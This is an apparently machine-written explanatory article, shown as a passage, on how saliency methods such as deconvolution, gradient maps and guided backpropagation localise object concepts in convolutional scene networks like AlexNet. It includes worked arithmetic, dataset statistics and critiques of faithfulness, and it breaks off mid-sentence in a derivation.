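# Localising object concepts in convolutional networks with deconvolution and saliency maps

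## Scene images, object concepts and convolutional networks

Convolutional neural networks are image-recognition programs that apply small blocks of learned weights at every position of a picture, layer after layer, and then output a score for each category. Many classify objects, such as teapots or dog breeds, while scene networks classify the kind of place a photograph shows, such as a bedroom, a street or a bookstore.

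Object concepts are the kinds of object and surface that people label in scene images, such as bed, lamp, wall and sky. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) found that parts of a scene network respond to particular objects, including beds and lamps, although its training labels were only for places. Localising an object concept means finding where in the image the network's response to it comes from. Several methods show this as a saliency map, which marks some regions of the image as important. Deconvolution runs the network's layers in reverse, from an internal response back to pixels. Gradient maps use the derivative of a category's score with respect to each pixel, and class activation maps combine the responses of a late layer. Researchers then compare the marked regions with outlines that people have drawn around the objects.

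Much of the early work used the 2012 network AlexNet. It is long out of date for recognising images, and transformers have replaced convolutional networks in some areas of computer vision. But AlexNet is small enough to follow by hand, and in 2026 researchers were still working out what people can learn from heat maps of this kind.

### One bedroom image, layer by layer

A colour photograph of a bedroom, 227 pixels on each side, enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each a block of weights covering 11 by 11 pixels in all three colours. The network places each filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. It repeats this calculation at four-pixel steps across and down the image, an operation called convolution. The filter fits at (227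 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions along each side, so the sums form a 55 by 55 grid called the filter's feature map. A unit is a filter together with its feature map, and an activation is a single number in that map.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a smaller filter, one that covers 3 by 3 pixels of a grey image and has the weights −1, 0, 1 in each row. On a plain wall, the weighted sum is zero. At the left edge of a lampshade, where the brightness rises from 50 to 200, each row contributes 150 and the sum is 450. At the right edge, where the brightness falls back to 50, the sum is −450. The network then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero, so only the left edge of the lampshade remains in this filter's map. In practice, the weights come from training rather than being written by hand. Training starts with random weights and gradually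 adjusts them, over a great many labelled images, to raise the score of the correct label.

The next step is max pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each 3 by 3 window and drops the rest. The windows sit two positions apart, so the map shrinks from 55 by 55 to 27 by 27. A lamp that moves by a few pixels now gives nearly the same map. However, the pooled map does not show which of the nine positions held the largest activation, so deconvolution needs a separate record of those positions.

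From the second layer on, filters work on feature maps instead of colours. A filter in the third layer covers 3 by 3 positions in all 256 maps below it, so its sum can combine, say, a horizontal edge with a cloth-like texture into a response to bedding. After five convolutional layers and a last pooling step, 256 maps of 6 by 6 remain, or 9,216 numbers. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each follow, and every unit in the first has its own weight for each of those numbers. These units are not arranged in a grid, so they have no position. The final layer gives one class score per category, and the scene network of Zhou and colleagues had 205 categories. Our photograph might get 14 for bedroom, 11 for hotel room and −3 for canyon. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and a lead of 3 points makes bedroom about 20 times as probable as hotel room. Saliency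 maps for a category usually start from the class score, before the softmax.

### Why late feature maps are coarse

The receptive field of an activation is the part of the image that can affect it. For a network with a single path from input to output, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

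where $k_l$ is the width of the window in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the step (the stride) by which the window moves in layer $i$. AlexNet's first layer has a window of 11, so $r = 11$. The pooling window adds (3 − 1) × 4 = 8 pixels and brings it to 19. The second convolution has a window of 5, and by then one position corresponds to 4 × 2 = 8 pixels, so it adds 4 × 8 = 32 more. Carrying on in the same way gives the whole network:

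| Layer | Units | Map size | Pixels between neighbours | Receptive field, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 | 55 × 55 | 4 | 11 |
| Pooling 1 | 96 | 27 × 27 | 8 | 19 |
| Convolution 2 | 256 | 27 × 27 | 8 | 51 |
| Pooling 2 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 16 | 67 |
| Convolution 3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 16 | 99 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 16 | 131 |
| Convolution 5 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 16 | 163 |
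| Pooling 5 | 256 | 6 × 6 | 32 | 195 |

The feature map is coarse only because of the strides, which multiply to 16 and reduce 227 pixels to 13 positions. The receptive field grows because each further window takes in neighbouring positions, which lie further and further apart in the image. It is easy to confuse cell size with receptive field when looking at a heat map. If a map from the fifth convolution is enlarged to the size of the photograph, each activation fills a cell 16 pixels wide. But the activation can depend on a square 163 pixels wide, about half the area of the picture, so a bright cell over the lamp may result from the headboard.

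In practice, pixels near the centre of the receptive field affect the activation more, because they have more paths to it, and measured receptive fields are much smaller than the theoretical ones. Among later networks, ResNet-50 has a theoretical receptive field of 483 pixels and Inception-ResNet-v2 one of 3,039, as calculated by Araujo and colleagues. Both are wider than the usual input image, so a late activation in these networks can depend on any pixel.

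### The image collections

Four collections of photographs recur in this research, and they differ mainly in what people wrote down about each picture.

The version of ImageNet that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* has 1,000 object categories and about 1.2 million training images, each with one label. Many of the images also have boxes around the labelled object, but none have outlines. On average, the labelled object appears 1.61 times per image and fills 35.8% of the frame. Many of the photographs show more than one kind of object, although people often describe ImageNet pictures as showing only one. When Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated the validation images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, they found objects from several ImageNet categories in 33.3% of them and judged about 12% of the original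 labels wrong. One picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone.

Images in Places have only scene labels. To build the dataset, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Places*, combined scene words with common adjectives ("sunny", "messy"), downloaded about 60 million candidate images and had online workers judge whether each one showed the intended place. The dataset contains 10.6 million photographs in 434 categories. Most scene networks in this literature were trained on one of two subsets, with 205 or 365 categories. AlexNet trained on the smaller subset classifies 50% of test images correctly, compared with about 0.5% for random guessing. Some of the errors are due to the labels, since a photograph can reasonably belong to more than one scene category.

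The outlines come from SUN and ADE20K. SUN, described in *SUN Database* (Xiao, Ehinger and colleagues, 2014), has 131,072 images in 908 scene categories, and annotators traced the objects in a large share of them. An average image contains 16.8 objects of about nine kinds. The average box around an object fills 8.6% of the image, a quarter of the ImageNet figure, or about 15 of the 169 cells in AlexNet's 13 by 13 grid. The average fork covers 0.09% of its image, less than a sixth of one cell, so no map at that resolution could trace it.

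ADE20K is the most thorough of the four. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes how a single expert annotated about 25,000 scenes down to the parts of objects, with an average of 19.5 objects per image. The set of pixels that an annotator assigns to an object is its object mask. Scores for saliency maps usually treat the mask as the truth, although annotations vary slightly. When the same expert redid 61 images six months later, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. The disagreements were split almost evenly between different boundaries, different names for the same object ("car" or "truck") and objects missed in one of the two rounds.

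Scenes are better suited to studying object concepts than pictures of single objects. A network trained to recognise faces may divide them into parts other than those people have words for, such as eyes and noses, and work equally well. There is then nothing to check a unit against. A bedroom contains a bed, a lamp, a cabinet, walls and a floor, all of which have names and many of which also appear in other kinds of scene. Their relative positions vary freely, so a unit that responds to beds is unlikely to be tracking one fixed arrangement. The training labels don't identify these objects, so if a unit responds to beds, that response emerged because beds help to distinguish bedrooms from other places.

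Some objects help identify a scene more than others. In SUN, every image with a bathtub shows a bathroom, while walls appear in 330 scene categories and do little to distinguish them. Even a list of all the objects in an image may not be enough to identify the scene. When Xiao and colleagues matched images by their object counts alone, one of the closest pairs was an indoor stage and the outside of a mosque, because both were full of people. A scene network can therefore gain from layout and texture as well as from objects, and its strong responses may not all correspond to nameable things.

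### Intersection over union

To compare a saliency map with an object mask, researchers usually choose a threshold, keep the pixels above it and measure how well the remaining region fits the mask. The standard measure is intersection over union, also known as the Jaccard index. For a region $A$ and a mask $B$ it is

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

that is, the number of pixels the two share, divided by the number that either one covers. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

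Suppose the bed's mask has 12,000 pixels and the map marks 10,000, of which 8,000 lie on the bed. Together they cover 12,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 14,000 pixels, so the score is 8,000/14,000, or 0.57. The map covers two thirds of the bed, and four fifths of its marked pixels are in the right place, but the score is lower than either fraction because it counts both the missed pixels and those marked outside the bed. Very different failures can also get similar scores. A spot of 3,000 pixels in the middle of the pillow gets 3,000/12,000 = 0.25, while a map that marks all 51,529 pixels of the photograph gets 0.23.

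The grid also lowers the scores for small objects. A lamp 24 pixels wide and 40 high, lying flush with the corner of a cell, touches six cells of a 13 by 13 map, or 1,536 pixels. A map that marks exactly those six cells scores 960/1,536 = 0.63, even though every marked cell overlaps the lamp. The recognition score applies the same ratio to a whole group of feature maps, so it has the same problems.

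### Three questions put to one heat map

Readers take a heat map over a bedroom photograph to show where the bed is, what activates a certain unit, or which pixels the label "bedroom" depends on. These can be three different parts of the same picture.

Suppose the map outlines the bed in a bedroom image almost perfectly. Painting over the bed in the colour of the wall lowers the bedroom score only from 14 to 13.8, while painting over only the lamp lowers it to 6. The score therefore depends far more on the lamp than on the bed. A unit in the fifth layer may still respond strongly to the bed and stop responding when the bed is removed, but this hardly affects the score if later layers give the unit little weight. The map locates the bed accurately and may fairly represent what the unit responds to, but it is wrong about which object led the network to classify the image as a bedroom.

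Localisation is agreement between a map and the object's location, and it can be tested with an object mask. Faithfulness is agreement between a map and the pixels on which the output depends. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines it as marking all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Testing faithfulness requires changing the image and running the network again.

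In their work on object detectors, Zhou and colleagues took scenes with outlined objects and deleted the objects one by one, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the correct class score least, until the network misclassified the scene. The bed remained in 87% of the reduced bedroom images. In the other 13%, the network recognised a bedroom without a bed, so the lamp example is plausible. The bed may still have contributed to the original score in those cases, because when two objects are each sufficient, either one looks dispensable while the other is present. To study individual units, Zhou and colleagues instead slid a small patch across the image and recorded how much one unit's activation changed.

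A map can score on localisation even if it has no connection to the network, because scenes have a typical layout. In ADE20K, a fixed template with sky at the top, then wall and building, and floor at the bottom labels 20.9% of the pixels correctly in an average image. A map that always highlighted the lower middle of the image would overlap many beds.

A saliency map can locate an object well without showing what the classifier used, and the clearest recent cases come from medical imaging. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) reports that, in a standard set of brain scans, the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. A map that closely matches the tumour may therefore still miss what a classifier used. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) introduces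 a map, PACE, that matches radiologists' boxes better than the alternatives when the required overlap is loose. However, it agrees less well with what the classifier depends on, as measured by covering parts of the image, and this held for all three network designs tested. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports the reverse for a detector of AI-made images, where one of the heat maps compared beat the control for faithfulness but located the target regions worse than a random map did.

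## Deconvolution, gradients and guided backpropagation step by step

Deconvolution, the gradient map and guided backpropagation each start from one number inside a network, such as an activation or the class score for "bedroom", and work back from it to the pixels of a particular photograph. Each needs one forward pass, one backward pass and no further training. All three treat convolutions and pooling the same way. They differ mainly in how they handle the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero in the forward pass. This difference largely determines whether the result looks like a line drawing of a dog or a scatter of bright dots.

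### Running the layers in reverse

Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, attached a reversed copy of each layer to a network that they had already trained. Zeiler had earlier used such reversed networks to learn features without labels, but here they learn nothing and only project activations back to pixels. For a unit in the fifth layer and a photograph of a bedroom, the steps are:

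1. Run the photograph forward through the network. In every max-pooling window, record which position held the largest value. These records are the pooling switches.
2. Choose one activation, normally the largest in the unit's feature map, and set all other activations in the layer to zero, including those of the other units.
3. Unpool: if the layer ended in max pooling, put each value back at the position its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
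4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
5. Filter: apply the layer's own filters in transposed form, which gives an estimate of the feature maps in the layer beneath.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer, until the result is three grids of pixels.

The filtering step is easiest to follow with the small lampshade filter, which has the weights −1, 0, 1 in each of its three rows and gave 450 at the lampshade's left edge. On the way back, the transposed filter multiplies those nine weights by 450 and adds the products to the nine pixels that the filter had covered. The left column gets −450, the middle column 0 and the right column 450. This is a dark stripe next to a bright one, or in other words a picture of a left edge. Where several filters or positions cover the same pixel, their contributions add up. (In code, it amounts to flipping each filter vertically and horizontally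 and then convolving as usual.)

Deconvolution draws the pattern that the filter detects, at the place where the filter responded and with a strength that depends on the activation. Despite its name, it does not invert the convolution. It cannot recover the original brightness values of 50 and 200, because values of 100 and 250 would also have given 450.

The switches put the pattern in the right place, which the pooled map alone does not show. Near the top of the network, in AlexNet's fifth convolution, neighbouring positions lie 16 pixels apart, so an error of two positions would shift that part of the drawing by 32 pixels. But the switches come from one particular photograph, and they carry some of its layout into every projection. Zeiler and Fergus give this as the reason a projection resembles a small piece of the original image. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) later found, in *Salient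 deconvolutional networks*, that for deep layers choosing a different unit hardly changes the picture.

Zeiler and Fergus say they rectify on the way down because feature maps are never negative on the way up, so a reconstruction of one should not be negative either. They mention only in a footnote that they also tried keeping a value only where the forward activation was above zero, and dropped this rule because the pictures were much less clear. The rejected rule is the one that produces a gradient map, so in effect they chose between the two methods by looking at the pictures.

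A projection also covers only one activation, a general shortcoming that Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge. The class score depends on thousands of activations together, and a clear picture of one does not show how heavily the later layers weight it.

### What the projections showed

Zeiler and Fergus trained a network similar to AlexNet on ImageNet for these experiments. For each of a random selection of feature maps in layers 2 to 5, they found the nine strongest activations across the 50,000 validation images, projected each one separately and showed the projections beside the matching image patches.

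Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. The layer 3 projections showed printed text and textures such as mesh patterns. Layer 4 was more specific to particular categories, with one map responding to dog faces and another to birds' legs. Layer 5 showed whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in a range of poses. The variety within each group of nine also grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers ignore more differences in position and appearance.

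The nine patches for one map in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, because their foreground objects were all different. The projections left out those objects and showed the grass behind them. Someone who had looked only at the patches would probably have missed this, which is perhaps the best argument for projecting activations. The result is also an early sign of a unit that responds to a surface of the kind people outline in scene images, in a network whose labels were mostly for foreground objects.

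It is harder to judge how far this generalises, because the top nine activations out of 50,000 images show only the extreme end of a feature map's range. A map whose nine strongest responses are all to dogs may also respond to many other things at half that strength. Zeiler and Fergus identified the themes by eye and did not count how many maps had one.

The projections also had a practical use that doesn't depend on such readings. When Zeiler and Fergus applied them to AlexNet, they saw that the first layer contained mostly very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between, and that the second layer showed artefacts caused by the first layer's large four-pixel step. They therefore reduced the first layer's filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and its step to two pixels. The top-5 error, which is the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses,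 fell from 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%.

### Covering parts of the image with a grey square

To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and reran the network at every position. Each time, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activation in the layer-5 feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image.

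The first of three photographs shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The strongest feature map responds to the dog's face. When the square covers the face, the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian" both fall. If the square hides the face but not the ball, the network predicts "tennis ball".

In the other two photographs, the strongest feature map and the class probability depend on different parts of the image. In a picture labelled "car wheel", the strongest map responds to the lettering on the car, while the class probability depends most on the wheel. In a picture of an Afghan hound with several people, the strongest map responds to the faces, while the class probability drops when the square covers the dog. These are real cases of the difference illustrated by the bed and the lamp in the bedroom example.

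In all three cases, the map's activity fell when the square covered the region in the projection. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that this validates their other projections too. That seems too strong, partly because the number of images was small, but also because the test confirms only the location of the projection, not the pattern shown there. A plain crop of the photograph around the strongest activation would also have passed, because covering that region lowers the activation whatever pattern the projection shows.

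They also took the fall in class probability as evidence that the network locates the object rather than just relying on the surroundings. The fall shows that the object matters, but it does not rule out that the background matters too, since the score may need both. A probability can also fall simply because another class has gained. This may be part of what happens in the Pomeranian picture, with the ball class gaining once the face is gone.

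Another problem is that a uniform grey square can add evidence as well as remove it, because it has four sharp edges and convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the colour of the patch changed which regions seemed important. Their software therefore lets the user choose the colour or fill the patch with random pixel values, as Zhou and colleagues had done in their work on object detectors.

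### The gradient map

Sliding a square over the image requires a separate forward pass for each position. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) proposed a map that requires only one backward pass and applies directly to the class score.

Their starting point is a classifier so simple that the importance of a pixel is obvious. If the class score were a weighted sum of the pixels,

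$$S_c(I) = w_c^{\top} I + b_c,$$

then the size of each weight would show how much the score depends on that pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a given photograph $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion gives a linear function that approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^{\top}(I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ has one entry for each colour value of each pixel. If an entry is 0.02, raising the corresponding colour value by 5 raises the score by about 0.1. For a network made only of convolutions, ReLUs, max pooling and fully connected layers, the approximation is exact as long as the change is too small to switch any ReLU on or off or to change which input is largest in any pooling window. Backpropagation, which computes derivatives during training, gives all the entries of $w$ in one pass from the score back to the pixels.

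Each pixel has three entries, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest in absolute value:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k \in \{R,G,B\}} |w_{ijk}|$$

Taking absolute values discards the sign of the derivatives, which tends to help with photographs. A ball gets negative derivatives if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background, although the object is the same. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give this explanation in *SmoothGrad* after observing that absolute values produced clearer maps on ImageNet. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard collection, they recommend keeping the sign. They also cap the brightest 1% of pixels before displaying a map, because a few extreme derivatives can otherwise leave the rest of the picture almost black.

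The derivative is that of the class score rather than of the probability, and the softmax shows why this matters. The derivative of the probability $P_c$ is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial I} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - \sum_{d} P_d\,\frac{\partial S_d}{\partial I}\right)$$

where $d$ runs over all classes. A pixel could stand out in this map only because it counts against "hotel room", without adding anything to the score for "bedroom". And if the network is almost certain of its answer, $P_c$ is close to 1, the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel, and the map fades away.

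Simonyan and colleagues describe the map as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. This description applies to very small changes. Painting over a lamp is a large change, and a pixel with a tiny derivative can still belong to an object whose removal would change the network's answer. A gradient map and a grey-square map of the same photograph can therefore differ without either being wrong.

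### From a gradient map to a box

Simonyan and colleagues expected the marked pixels to lie on the object and tested this in the ImageNet localisation challenge of 2013. Since the brightest pixels may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, say the face of a dog, they used the map as a starting point for a segmentation by colour:

1. Treat the 5% of pixels with the highest values in the map as a sample of the object, and the 30% with the lowest values as a sample of the background.
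2. Fit a model of the typical colours to each sample.
3. Let GraphCut, a standard segmentation algorithm, assign every pixel to object or background.
4. Keep the largest connected piece of the object and draw a box around it.

They repeated this for each of the network's five highest-scoring classes. The challenge counted an image as correct if at least one of the five answers had the right label and a box whose intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.5. The method failed on 46.4% of the test images, while the winner, which trained on boxes, failed on 29.9%. But the method beat the group's entry from the year before, an older technique that also trained on boxes and failed on 50.0%.

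This is a good result for a network trained without bounding boxes, and it shows that gradient maps contain real information about where objects are. The error also includes images that the network labelled wrongly. On the validation images, it missed the correct label in 17.7% of cases. If the test images were about as difficult, roughly 29 of the 46 points came from images with a correct label but a poor box, which is about a third of the correctly labelled images.

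It is unclear how much the gradient map contributed to the localisation, because GraphCut supplied the outlines. The task is also easier on ImageNet than on scenes, since ImageNet's labelled objects fill much more of the frame. Sampling the top 5% of pixels works well for a large dog, but when a lamp occupies 2% of a bedroom image, more than half of the sampled pixels must lie outside the lamp.

### Three rules for the ReLU

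Simonyan and colleagues also compared their map with deconvolution, layer by layer. At a convolution, the derivative passes down through the flipped filter, as in Zeiler and Fergus's filtering step. In a max-pooling window, a small change to any value except the maximum has no effect on the output, so the whole derivative goes to the maximum's position, as in unpooling with switches. Deconvolution also skips contrast normalisation, a rescaling step in AlexNet, but according to Mahendran and Vedaldi this makes little difference to the pictures. The main difference between the two methods is therefore how they handle the ReLU.

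Let $x$ be a number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, and let $r$ be the signal that reaches the same ReLU from the layer above on the backward pass. The gradient passes $r$ on if $x$ was positive. Deconvolution passes $r$ on if $r$ itself is positive, whatever the value of $x$.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two conditions in a method called guided backpropagation, which passes $r$ on only if both $x$ and $r$ are positive. Their network had no max pooling and shrank its feature maps by using larger steps in some of the convolutions, so there were no switches to record. They could still draw what each filter in the first three layers responds to without using a photograph, but in higher layers deconvolution no longer gave recognisable images. Their explanation is that an early filter responds to one pattern, while a later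 unit responds to many different-looking inputs that no single picture can represent. Drawing what a later unit responds to therefore requires information from a particular photograph. Without switches, guided backpropagation takes this information from the ReLU pattern, the record of which activations were above zero on the forward pass.

Written with brackets that equal 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise, the rules are:

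$$r_{\text{gradient}} = r\,[x>0], \qquad r_{\text{deconvolution}} = r\,[r>0], \qquad r_{\text{guided}} = r\,[x>0]\,[r>0]$$

A row of four activations is enough to tell them apart:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input $x$ | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Forward output of the ReLU | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Backward signal $r$ | −1 | 4 | 5 | −3 |
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
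| Deconvolution | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

At position 1 the ReLU was on, and raising its activation would lower the value being explained. The gradient passes back −1, while deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard this negative signal. At position 2 the ReLU was off. Changing its input slightly, from −1 to −0.9, would leave its output at zero, so the position had no influence on the value being explained, but deconvolution still passes back a signal of 4. All three methods agree on position 3, where the ReLU was on and raising its activation would increase the value, and on position 4.

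Published descriptions sometimes get position 2 wrong. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) says that deconvolution and guided backpropagation both send a signal through a ReLU only if the ReLU was on for the given input. That is true of guided backpropagation but not of deconvolution.

### Clearer pictures and what they leave out

These small differences, applied at every layer, produce very different images. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe the gradient map as well localised but fuzzy, and deconvolution as reproducing edges and shapes accurately while spreading further across the image. To find the cause, they combined two ways of reversing the pooling (using switches, or always placing the value in the centre of the window) with four ways of reversing the ReLU (the three rules above, or passing everything on unchanged). On a photograph of a trilobite,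 edges appeared only in the versions that removed negative signals on the way down. The ReLU pattern made the picture sharper. The switches helped only slightly, although they seem so important in the original method. Using both ReLU conditions without switches gave an arguably crisper picture than ordinary deconvolution did.

Springenberg and colleagues had seen much the same. To compare the methods on their own network, they replaced the larger steps with max pooling after training, which made switches available. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, whereas deconvolution failed completely without them. Adding pooling after training might have put deconvolution at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a copy of AlexNet that had used pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures.

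The sharp images published for deconvolution have been harder to reproduce. Mahendran and Vedaldi got blurrier results than those in the 2014 paper. They suspected that Zeiler and Fergus's modified network explained the difference, but they could not obtain a copy to check.

None of these comparisons measures whether the picture is right. The gradient map at least has a definite meaning, even when it looks like noise, because it is a derivative. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation do not compute the derivative of anything in the network, and Springenberg and colleagues say that guided backpropagation does not produce a true gradient.

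A very small network shows what can go wrong. Suppose a pixel with the value $x$ feeds two identical units, A and B, and the class score is three times A minus three times B:

$$S = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 0$$

The score is always zero, whatever the pixel's value. For a positive $x$, the gradient adds 3 from A and −3 from B, correctly giving zero. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard the −3 at B's ReLU and assign the pixel a value of 3. Paths in real networks rarely cancel so exactly, but many have opposite signs, and a method that drops the negative ones at every layer will tend to highlight whatever has strong edges. Removing negative values from a finished gradient map is a much milder step, because the paths have already been added together.

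This may be why guided backpropagation does poorly at telling classes apart. Smilkov and colleagues compared maps for two classes in the same photograph, such as a cat and a dog, where each map should concentrate on its own animal. Guided backpropagation separated the classes least well of the methods they tried, though they did not identify the cause. In a separate comparison of 200 random images, they found that its maps were the sharpest but tended to fail when the background was uniform. They judged the maps by eye, but their findings are consistent with the arithmetic.

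### Later changes to the gradient map

Integrated gradients, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight line from a black image to the photograph, then multiplies it by each pixel's change in value. A pixel therefore still gets credit if the score levels off before the line reaches the photograph. SmoothGrad adds different random noise to each of about 50 copies of the photograph and averages their gradient maps, because gradients can change sharply between images that look identical.

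The older methods are still in use, mostly in smaller roles. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists the gradient map as a baseline for judging newer methods, and deconvolution as a tool for debugging and for seeing what filters have learned. *Soft-CAM* (2025) reports that guided backpropagation has performed consistently well for classifiers of retinal images.

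Researchers have also changed the backward pass in newer kinds of model. *DEX-AR* (2026) explains the output of models that describe images in words, keeping only positive gradients. This raised the intersection over union with the objects from 24.54% to 33.05% for LLaVA, but by only 0.65 points for PaliGemma. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) traces the output of language models by replacing the derivative at each activation function $f$ with the ratio $f(x)/x$. For a ReLU, this ratio equals the ordinary gradient, 1 above zero and 0 below, so the replacement only makes a difference for smoother functions.

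Object masks make it possible to measure progress since 2013. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tested a range of methods on ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, using 565 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. It measured how much of each map's weight fell inside the object mask. The plain gradient map scored 0.411, SmoothGrad 0.517 and the paper's own backward rule 0.711. The paper also tested faithfulness by removing the most highly marked 20% of the image and tracking the network's output, with lower scores being better. SmoothGrad did best of these three on that test, at 7.02, followed by the paper's rule at 7.48 and the plain gradient map at 8.08.

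## How much a deconvolution image depends on the unit it is drawn for

The pooling switches are the same for every unit, and so is the ReLU pattern in the methods that use it. If these determine most of a deconvolution image, a clear drawing of a bed does not show that the chosen unit responds to beds, even though people usually read the image as a description of that unit.

### Swapping the unit and keeping the photograph

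Zeiler and Fergus made each feature map's projections from the photographs that activated it most, and the selection of photographs alone reveals a lot about the unit. Nine photographs of dogs will probably give projections that show dogs, even if the backward pass adds no information about the unit.

To test how much the starting unit matters, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and kept its switches and ReLU pattern fixed. They then started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit picked at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. They tested the last pooling layer and the class scores, using deconvolution, the gradient map and a hybrid with guided backpropagation's ReLU rule. Changing the starting point barely changed the images, especially in the deeper layer, where the image for the winning class looked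 much like the image for an arbitrary class.

Projections from different layers cover different areas of the photograph because their units have different receptive fields. This can make the projections look selective, but a network with random filters gives projections limited to the same areas. When Mahendran and Vedaldi brightened the faint values in a projection, they found that the pattern continued well beyond the part that had been visible.

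They compare the switches and the ReLU pattern to phase in a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves, each with a phase (its position) and an amplitude (its strength). Replacing the amplitudes with random numbers while keeping the phases leaves the edges of the original image recognisable. The switches and the ReLU pattern likewise record where activations occurred but not how strong they were, so a backward pass can start from almost any values and still produce an image of the house.

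### The foreground comes from the ReLU pattern

The pictures are of some use for finding objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested them on 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the foreground object. They started each map from the highest class score and turned the map into a region with GrabCut, a relative of the GraphCut algorithm in Simonyan and colleagues' experiment. As a baseline, they gave GrabCut the same blurred blob in the centre of every image.

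| Map passed to GrabCut | Intersection over union, AlexNet (%) | Intersection over union, VGG-16 (%) | Pixels labelled correctly, AlexNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 57.07 | 56.33 | 82.82 |
| Hybrid | 55.57 | 56.25 | 82.31 |
| Deconvolution | 48.26 | 48.16 | 75.85 |
| Fixed central blob (no network) | 46.27 | 46.27 | 78.97 |

Deconvolution beat the blob by only two points of intersection over union, and it labelled fewer pixels correctly. The gradient map nearly matched an earlier system that used boxes for 60,000 training images and scored 57.3. GrabCut contributed to all of these scores, since a similar blob in the earlier work reached only 24.0. GrabCut may also explain why the sharper hybrid did no better than the fuzzy gradient map, because a map that concentrates on an object's edges can leave holes in the region.

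Deconvolution images and saliency maps differ here because deconvolution ignores the ReLU pattern, the record of which units were above zero in the forward pass. In a late layer of a network trained on ImageNet, most filters respond to parts of objects, so many are above zero over the house and most are at zero over the sky. In the backward pass of a saliency map, the ReLU pattern blocks the signal wherever a unit was at zero, whichever class score the signal came from. The signals that get through lie mostly over the house, so the map outlines the house whether it is drawn for "church", "barn" or "goldfish".

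The pooling switches can't do this, because they record a maximum position in every pooling window, even when all the activations in it are zero. Overall, though, they contain more detail about the photograph than the ReLU pattern does. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct an image from AlexNet's output plus the switches, the ReLU pattern or both. The switches alone gave a 36% lower error than the ReLU pattern alone, and using both lowered the error by a further 15%.

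### Why random filters redraw the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what the backward pass draws when the network has learned nothing at all. Their simplest network has one convolutional layer with many small random filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer of random weights that gives the class scores. Guided backpropagation then works as follows:

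1. The backward pass starts from one class score. About half of the weights leading down from it are negative, and guided backpropagation discards those signals.
2. At each patch of the image, the ReLU pattern removes the filters whose weighted sum was negative there. The filters that remain all match the patch at least slightly.
3. The backward pass adds up the remaining filters. Their differences are random and average out, which leaves the pattern they share, namely the patch itself.
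4. The patches overlap and together give back the photograph.

The third step rests on a property of random vectors. If a filter $w$ has independent Gaussian weights with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, and $y$ is the patch, then

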